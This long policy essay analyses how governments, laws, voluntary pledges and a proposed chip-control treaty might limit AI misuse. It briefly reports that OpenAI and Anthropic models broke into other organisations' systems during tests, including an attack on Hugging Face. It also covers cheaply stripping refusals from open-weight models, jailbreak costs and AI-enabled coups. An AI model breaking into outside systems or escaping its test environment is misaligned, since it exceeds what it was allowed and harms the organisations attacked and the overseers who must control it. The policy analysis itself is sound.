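Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity briefly gave it some bargaining power. By September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had given the US government access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Even if every American developer had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Department could still have downloaded an open-weight model and adapted it. That model would have been somewhat weaker, but no supplier could have objected.

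The evidence therefore suggests that a customer refused by one developer can turn to another, at least if the customer is as large as the Pentagon and several models can do the work. No published evidence shows that the Department then used a competitor's model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, though outsiders would be unlikely to find out about such use on classified systems.

### When the enforcer is also the user

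Many proposals for controlling AI rely on governments to enforce limits that companies can't or won't. Governments have powers that developers lack, such as searching a building, prosecuting a thief or, as with Claude Fable 5 in June, taking a model offline worldwide. But governments are also customers, and few others have the means and motive to pursue some of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

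In February the Trump administration punished Anthropic for limits it considered too strict, and in June it restricted Fable 5 because it considered the safeguards too weak. The two decisions are compatible, since a state can want powerful tools for its own forces and want to deny them to foreigners. But they show that a government enforces the limits that suit its purposes, which may not be the ones that best protect the people it governs.

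Courts and Congress can check the administration. Lin ruled against it, Henderson would have done so too, and Congress can investigate the Department or change the law. But these checks are weakest where the two limits apply. Secrecy hides military and intelligence uses from most outsiders. The D.C. Circuit interprets unclear parts of FASCSA in the government's favour because national security is at stake. And the Department writes some of the rules it must follow, including Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023.

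Congress could resolve much of the original dispute by writing the two limits into law. An "all lawful uses" contract would then exclude mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department could no longer object that a company had set the limits. Someone with access to classified systems would still have to check that the Department complied, and Anthropic could not do this.

Until then, a developer that wants such limits has to negotiate them with a customer that can punish it. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would discourage companies from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic had told Lin that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. It still went public in November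 at a value of almost $2 trillion, so it could evidently afford to refuse. However, Lin's injunction had protected it from the broadest measures since March. A smaller company that earned most of its money from federal contracts might drop its limits as soon as an official objected.

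## Laws and voluntary pledges: who is bound by them

A developer may also give up a safety limit without pressure from officials. A company can rewrite its own rule when a competitor gets ahead, and voluntary rules don't bind companies that never adopted any. A law sets the same minimum for every developer it covers, but it works best on those with customers, staff or money in its jurisdiction.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

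Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests its models for severe dangers and responds to them. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

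Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will continue and set the pace. Amodei still opposes a general halt. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Transformer's headline on the change was "The end of voluntary pauses". The obvious objection to the new policy is that the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to press on before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

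That was too strong, because Anthropic has since slowed down. Amodei said in November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Anthropic chose the delay and its length, and nobody could have enforced either.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The federal framework for testing models' cyber abilities is also voluntary, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of the rules for developers and their business partners.

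A signatory that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later, but not a fine. The accord also covers only six companies. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which publish some of the most capable open-weight models, did not sign it.

### What the EU requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the basic duties of providers, the Act's word for companies that put models on the market. Providers must keep technical documentation, explain a model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

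Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a very large scale. Their providers must:

- test the models, including by trying to misuse them
- assess and reduce the risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the models and the computers that hold them against cyberattacks

The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train the model. A common estimate of that number is

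C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, so it would fall just over the line. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a less heavily trained model if it judges the model's abilities to be comparable. It may need that power for models made by distillation, which can reach similar abilities with less computing power.

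These duties require the developer to look for ways people could misuse the model and to reduce the risk, but they can't require every user to behave. A developer could therefore comply fully and still have a customer who gets forbidden help from the model.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. A company that refuses to sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

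Some developers of open-weight models are exempt from parts of the documentation duties, but this exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model must therefore assess and reduce the model's risks, just as OpenAI must for a hosted model. The rule is sensible but hard to satisfy, because the developer has to reduce most of the risk before publishing.

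### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission could not penalise providers of general-purpose models under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

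The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, and one with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. A company with a turnover of €50 million could owe up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, so small developers can't treat the fine as a minor expense.

The Commission normally starts by asking questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can demand documents and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information can be fined for that alone.

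The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq, it asked more than 30 companies that had failed to publish summaries of their training data about copyright and transparency. It sent separate questions about security, outside testing and monitoring to unnamed developers, including some of the most advanced. The figure of more than 30 companies in news reports therefore overstates the size of the safety inquiry. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their stricter duties. He represents providers before the AI Office and describes its approach before August as very cooperative.

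The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It thought the information the companies had volunteered was insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The Act may not cover those incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Legal experts cited by Hardwareluxx think the exemption applies here. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the law has a serious gap, because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released.

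By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, but it had held its powers for only ten weeks, so this is weak evidence of how strict it will be. Nobody yet knows whether it would recall a popular model that European businesses depend on.

### Companies abroad and copies at home

The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The August requests went to Chinese companies as well as Western ones. A foreign provider generally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact.

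Collecting a fine is harder. OpenAI and Google have European customers, offices and income to protect. A foreign developer that publishes a free model and earns nothing in Europe might ignore both the questions and the fine. The Commission could then restrict the model on the EU market and press the cloud companies and websites that supply it there, but the developer could keep publishing it elsewhere.

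A recall works well on a hosted model but can't remove downloaded copies of an open-weight one. People who alter those copies may also escape the provider's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, but removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

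A newer EU rule applies to users directly. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU and fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

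On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their app stores, search results and social networks. These companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so pressure on them could make the apps much harder for casual users to get. Someone who already has an altered image model on a laptop breaks the law by using it to make nudified images, but the police still have to find that person.

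### State laws in the United States

No federal statute sets safety duties for the most advanced models, so some states have written their own laws. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has focused on protecting employees who report risks.

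The table compares the California and New York laws with the accord and two bills in Congress. Details of the bills come from Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Measure | Who is covered | What is compulsory | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
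| California law | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
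| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Nothing | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed, as introduced) | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, with extra duties for larger ones | Publish reports on models; report incidents; outside audits for the largest | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Operators of systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in a year | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report incidents | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

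California's threshold for training calculations is ten times the EU's. The EU's stricter duties would therefore apply to the model in the earlier example, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, but California's would not.

California also lets each developer write its own framework. The developer must follow what it has published, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to break a promise secretly, but a company can still replace the promise with a weaker one. For example, the law would have let Anthropic withdraw its pledge to pause, as long as the company explained why.

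The fines are small for the largest companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. A penalty that grows daily, as in the FRONTIER Act, would be harder to ignore, but a full year of it would still cost such a company less than 2% of its annual revenue per violation.

The federal government is also putting pressure on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".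 Legislatures can weaken their rules under pressure, as companies can, but they have to do it in public.

### What Congress has proposed since the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. GAO's chatbot tests and the attack on Hugging Face have increased demand for legislation, but AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

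The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Commerce Department cut off Claude Fable 5 in June under export law, but it is disputed whether that law applies to hosted models. The bill would give the department clearer authority and a stated standard for using it.

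As introduced in July, the bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. On 19 November Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, released an outline that keeps stricter state laws and overrides only weaker ones. Blocking stricter state rules could lower the standard in some places. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet accepted the changes.

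The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain serious incidents. Its author, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the new Congress begins. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A shutdown order would also do little about an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

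Other proposals would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Senator Mark Warner would prohibit software made to get around AI safety controls, one of the few proposals aimed at people who defeat safeguards. His proposal could discourage people from selling such tools openly, but a user who gets around the controls with a clever prompt needs no software. The wording would also have to protect researchers who test safeguards, since they may need similar tools.

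In his own outline, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed independent tests, a government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei does ask for laws in the outline, so their disagreement is about whether to slow development or ban its most dangerous forms.

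Any bill will be hard to pass. Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 Senate votes, so they need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees. To override a veto by Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety rules, they would need two-thirds of each house, which means winning over about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

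Congress can investigate sooner. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five leading developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline for now, but from January those committees can subpoena documents and testimony.

### China's rules and the talks with Washington

China requires some of the measures that American companies adopt by choice. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China. A provider that finds a customer using its service for illegal activity must act, for example by warning the customer or closing the account. It must also keep records and report the case to the authorities.

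These rules cover services and exempt developers that don't offer one to the public in China. They focus largely on content the authorities consider illegal, including political speech, and contain no general ban on publishing model weights. In practice, the authorities can't enforce them against someone in another country who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately.

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were both released with weak safeguards against cyber misuse, which suggests that the rules have not led developers to build strong safeguards. Chinese regulators could act against Z.ai and Moonshot over a chatbot's political answers, yet the companies could still publish a model that helps write exploits.

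In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and, according to the US government, to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They expected their next exchange by November. The talks do not yet appear to have produced any public rule on safeguards or open-weight releases. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it places no duty on developers in either country; that would take a binding treaty.

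### What a law adds without a guarantee

A compulsory minimum has the greatest effect on developers with the weakest safeguards. If a law required every developer to raise the cost of a universal jailbreak to at least $5,000, a user who picks the model that is cheapest to jailbreak would have to pay at least 86 times the $58 that Timm and colleagues found in July. The law would have to cover every model good enough for the task, including open-weight models and those from foreign developers, because one capable model outside it would bring the price back down.

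Audits address a different weakness, which is that much of what the public knows about safeguards comes from the companies that sell the models, including Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its repaired classifier. An independent auditor with access to the records could check such claims, and a legal duty would give the auditor access even when the results might embarrass the company. But if the law only requires a developer to follow its own framework, an auditor could approve a company that follows a weak one.

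Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm their products cause. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let victims sue a developer when its AI system does something that would be illegal for a person to do. A company that expects to pay for a break-in has more reason to prevent it. Liability is a weaker deterrent for a small developer that can't afford the damages, or for one in a country where an American judgment can't be enforced. Strict liability for altered copies could also persuade developers to stop publishing weights, which would reduce misuse but also deprive researchers and small businesses of useful models.

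The law can also affect whether a company admits a failure. If disclosure would cost $30 million in lost sales and no law requires it, staying silent is cheaper. If the fine for hiding the failure is $300 million, staying silent saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below 10%. Protecting whistleblowers raises that chance, and the EU's AI Office has opened a channel for them. However, a company can report only what it knows, so it may look less hard for failures if it has to report them, unless the law also requires it to test and monitor its models.

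## Two proposals: control chips worldwide, or prepare for misuse

A law in one country does not stop developers elsewhere from releasing what it forbids. Some researchers therefore want governments to control AI worldwide by tracking the specialised chips that developers need to train it. Others expect dangerous AI abilities to spread whatever governments do, and would use the time before that happens to make misuse less harmful.

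### Bostrom's case for prevention

The philosophical argument for worldwide control predates today's chatbots. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or bring mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

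Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from materials found in every home. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it, and no government could have removed such common materials from the economy.

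His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade. In his description of the present arrangement, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

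Bostrom then considers possible solutions. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though people can avoid some especially dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives helps little against a weapon that one person can use. He suggests halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5% or 10%, since the remaining half would usually be enough to cause it. Threats of punishment don't deter someone who is willing to die. That leaves policing good enough to intercept nearly every attempt, and global governance strong enough to make every state carry it out.

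The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people have access. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. At one in a million, there would be about 8,000 such people among the world's 8 billion. A randomly chosen group of 100,000 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. A company that restricts a dangerous model to 100,000 users would therefore probably exclude all 8,000, even without screening anyone, while publishing the weights would exclude none of them.

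Bostrom illustrates the policing he has in mind by imagining everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software alerts officers to suspicious activity. The system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's economic output. He recognises that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

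Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, or that its truth would outweigh these dangers. He argues that ordinary law enforcement would be inadequate if almost anyone could devastate civilisation. AI has not clearly created that situation. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in the tasks needed to produce a virus. But Bostrom warns against waiting for proof, because governments would need years to build such a system and might get only days of warning.

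### A draft treaty to control chips

Watching AI chips would be far less intrusive than watching everyone. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It worked on technical AI safety until it began turning towards policy in 2023, as Barnett and Scher explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

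*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

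The treaty would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training on site | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from approved exceptions | More than two years |
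| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned, apart from approved exceptions | More than ten weeks |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are the most that anyone could keep together outside a monitored facility. The times in the table follow from

t = C / (n × s × u)

where C is the number of calculations, n the number of chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. With 16 chips, 2 × 10^15 calculations per second each and 50% use, 10^24 calculations take about 63 million seconds, or two years. A cheat with an unregistered group of chips could therefore exceed the limit only very slowly.

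The ban starts at a tenth of the training computation at which EU law presumes systemic risk. It would rule out training another model like gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 calculations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

Countries would have 120 days to move all larger groups of chips into declared facilities and register them, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Private owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors could check that use with cameras, by measuring power or by rerunning declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training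 currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, though work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

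Each country would set penalties strong enough to deter its own researchers. A country that broke the treaty could face sanctions or have to give up chips. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and they could do the same to a country that had never joined.

Even perfect compliance with the treaty would not make users respect the limits on today's models, because it restricts only the training of new models and lets people keep using the old ones. The treaty could stop misuse from becoming much more dangerous, but a person who already has a copy of GLM-5.3 could keep using it to look for ways to break into other people's computers.

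### Smuggled chips, hidden stocks and cheaper training

Gomes cites a smuggling case that gives some idea of what the treaty would have to stop. It involved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and the network operated for about eight months using false shipping papers. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips. Running together, they could perform 10^24 calculations in a little over two days.

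The smugglers were evading export controls, which are much weaker than a system that tracks each chip from the factory to its data centre, so the case doesn't show that the treaty would fail. But it shows how few chips would have to go missing for that to happen.

Chips that people already own are harder to track than new ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. A hidden stock of 5,000 falls in the uncertain range. New production will soon far exceed the old stock, but they rightly point out that the danger depends on the number of chips that remain hidden, not on their share of the total.

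The treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum and allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, which would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the agreement of every member of the ruling council, at first just the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies, as the draft partly expects, and decide whether a suspicion justified sanctions or an attack.

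More efficient training would weaken the limits even if nobody hid any chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 current chips after two and a half years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the calculations needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

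This is why the treaty bans research as well as large training runs. But a research ban is harder to enforce than a limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

A long negotiation would cause the same problem. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks. If training requirements fell to a third each year for nine years, a developer would end up needing about 1/20,000 as many calculations. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty. That would allow some action now but leave training unrestricted during the early stages.

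The plan's clearest gap is the models that people have already released. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 calculations, and many of these were open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using them. The limit on further training would prevent major upgrades, but removing a model's refusals takes far less computation. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on a million tokens of new examples takes 6 × 10^17 calculations, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins.

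Inspectors might notice misuse of a model large enough to need a registered data centre. But Scher and colleagues find it unclear how well anyone could monitor what finished models are doing, which is harder than detecting the training of a new one. Useful models are also getting cheaper to run. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The research ban would slow this trend, but many small models already run on ordinary computers.

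### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The treaty borrows much of its design from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group ever has. This is a good record for a technology more than 80 years old.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes part of this success to enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that gave inspectors something to control. AI chips are also a bottleneck. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. But China's own chip industry is growing, so this bottleneck may not last.

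The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most seriously after production. A country that wants a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, which gives inspectors another chance to notice. A developer that has trained one model can copy it at almost no cost, and people who receive the copies don't need the chips used to train it. The amount of material needed for a bomb also stays roughly constant because it depends on physics, while the number of calculations needed for a given AI model falls every year.

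Inspectors would also have many more places to watch, because three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be enough to bring their owner under the treaty. A university or medium-sized business could own that many, whereas few organisations own a nuclear reactor.

Finally, nuclear controls can fail occasionally and still be worth having. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues consider a single unsafe superintelligence comparable to a large nuclear war, so by their own standard an AI treaty could not allow even one such failure. They also say that a precedent shows only that a measure is possible, not that it would work for AI.

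### The power to enforce

A system strong enough to stop every dangerous project would give great power to the people who run it. Under the draft treaty, they could inspect training data, track researchers and approve exceptions to the limits, and they might be able to switch off chips remotely. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part. An official who could deny advanced AI to everyone else and quietly approve it for an ally would be well placed to attempt such a coup.

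The draft makes this concern more serious by allowing foreign inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive data centres of armies and intelligence agencies, in order to win their support. These organisations have the most experience in surveillance and force, and they may reject limits that a developer considers essential, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing would concentrate power even more. If a private company builds a superintelligence it can control, they expect one to ten people to command the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A treaty would prevent this and give governments time to design better institutions. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency could limit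 abuse.

The reply is strong if superintelligence is near and the first company to build it would gain a decisive lead. It is weaker if several competitors would build it at about the same time, because each would limit what the others could do. In that case the treaty would replace several rivals with one authority shared by two governments. The precedents also help less than Scher and colleagues suggest, since people have abused surveillance powers that began with narrow purposes.

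### Adapting to abilities that spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that such control blocks good uses as well as bad ones. The paper recommends complementing control with adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards.

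In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, expected harm depends partly on D, the damage from one successful project. A developer's safeguards make success slower and rarer but leave D unchanged. A hospital that keeps good backups reduces D, because an attack that would have closed it for a month closes it for a day instead. The backups work equally well whether the attacker jailbroke Claude, downloaded an open-weight model or used no AI at all.

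Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, is more critical of control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she considers adaptation more realistic and less authoritarian. Her central idea is the "adaptation buffer", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes as the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute's measurements suggest a buffer of four to seven months before open-weight models catch up.

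In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience, though for partly different reasons. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would place most defences against misuse outside the model, for example by improving the email filters that catch fraudulent messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

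The expectation of slow change is less reassuring when it comes to attackers. A bank may spend a year testing a new AI system before trusting it with customers' accounts, while a criminal can try one immediately and tolerate frequent failures. If organisations do adopt new tools slowly, defenders may be slow to adopt the ones they need during the buffer.

### Software repairs before the deadline

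Software patching shows how a buffer can help. Someone must find a flaw, confirm it, write a repair and distribute it, and then every organisation that uses the software must install it. Early access to a strong model speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up the later steps, as the backlog of repairs in Project Glasswing showed.

Suppose defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws, repair 1,000 a month and have five months before attackers get a comparable model. They will start the sixth month with 5,000 unrepaired flaws. If a restricted release or a better defence against copying gives them ten months, they can finish. They can also finish in five months by doubling the rate of repairs, without limiting anyone's model. A government could pay for more maintainers, or give maintainers AI tools that write and test repairs.

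The example assumes for simplicity that defenders find no new flaws along the way and that everyone installs the repairs immediately. In reality, a hospital may run an old scanner for years after its manufacturer stops updating it. Publishing a repair can also alert attackers to the flaw it fixes, so some users who install it late are worse off for a while. Automatic updates, or disconnecting equipment that nobody can update, may therefore help as much as finding more flaws.

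### A check when someone orders DNA

The useful check against biological misuse may come when a person tries to obtain materials. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks the customer's identity. If something looks wrong, staff can ask about the purpose or refuse the order.

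Even if an AI model gives someone a convincing explanation of what to order, the company can still refuse the order. Unlike a chatbot's developer, the company can also wait for evidence from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from the customer's laboratory. Screening is therefore useful even against someone who uses an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed.

A customer refused by one DNA supplier can go to a less careful one, just as a user can turn to a competing AI model. A list of known dangers can also miss new ones. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Resilience, like chip control, would then depend on a physical bottleneck and on rules that cover every supplier.

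### Attacks that may outrun any defence

Scher and colleagues consider resilience a noble but insufficient aim. Some technologies may permanently favour the attacker, if attacking is cheap and defending is prohibitively expensive. They give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, as perhaps in cybersecurity, attackers may get capable AI before defenders have secured critical systems. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought to defend against.

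When harm grows exponentially, a defence can save many lives without stopping an attack completely. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and doubles every four days, and a vaccine takes 100 days. After those 25 doublings, about 33 million people will be infected. If cleaner indoor air and good masks slow the doubling time to eight days, the number is about 6,000. These figures are invented, and real outbreaks don't grow so regularly.

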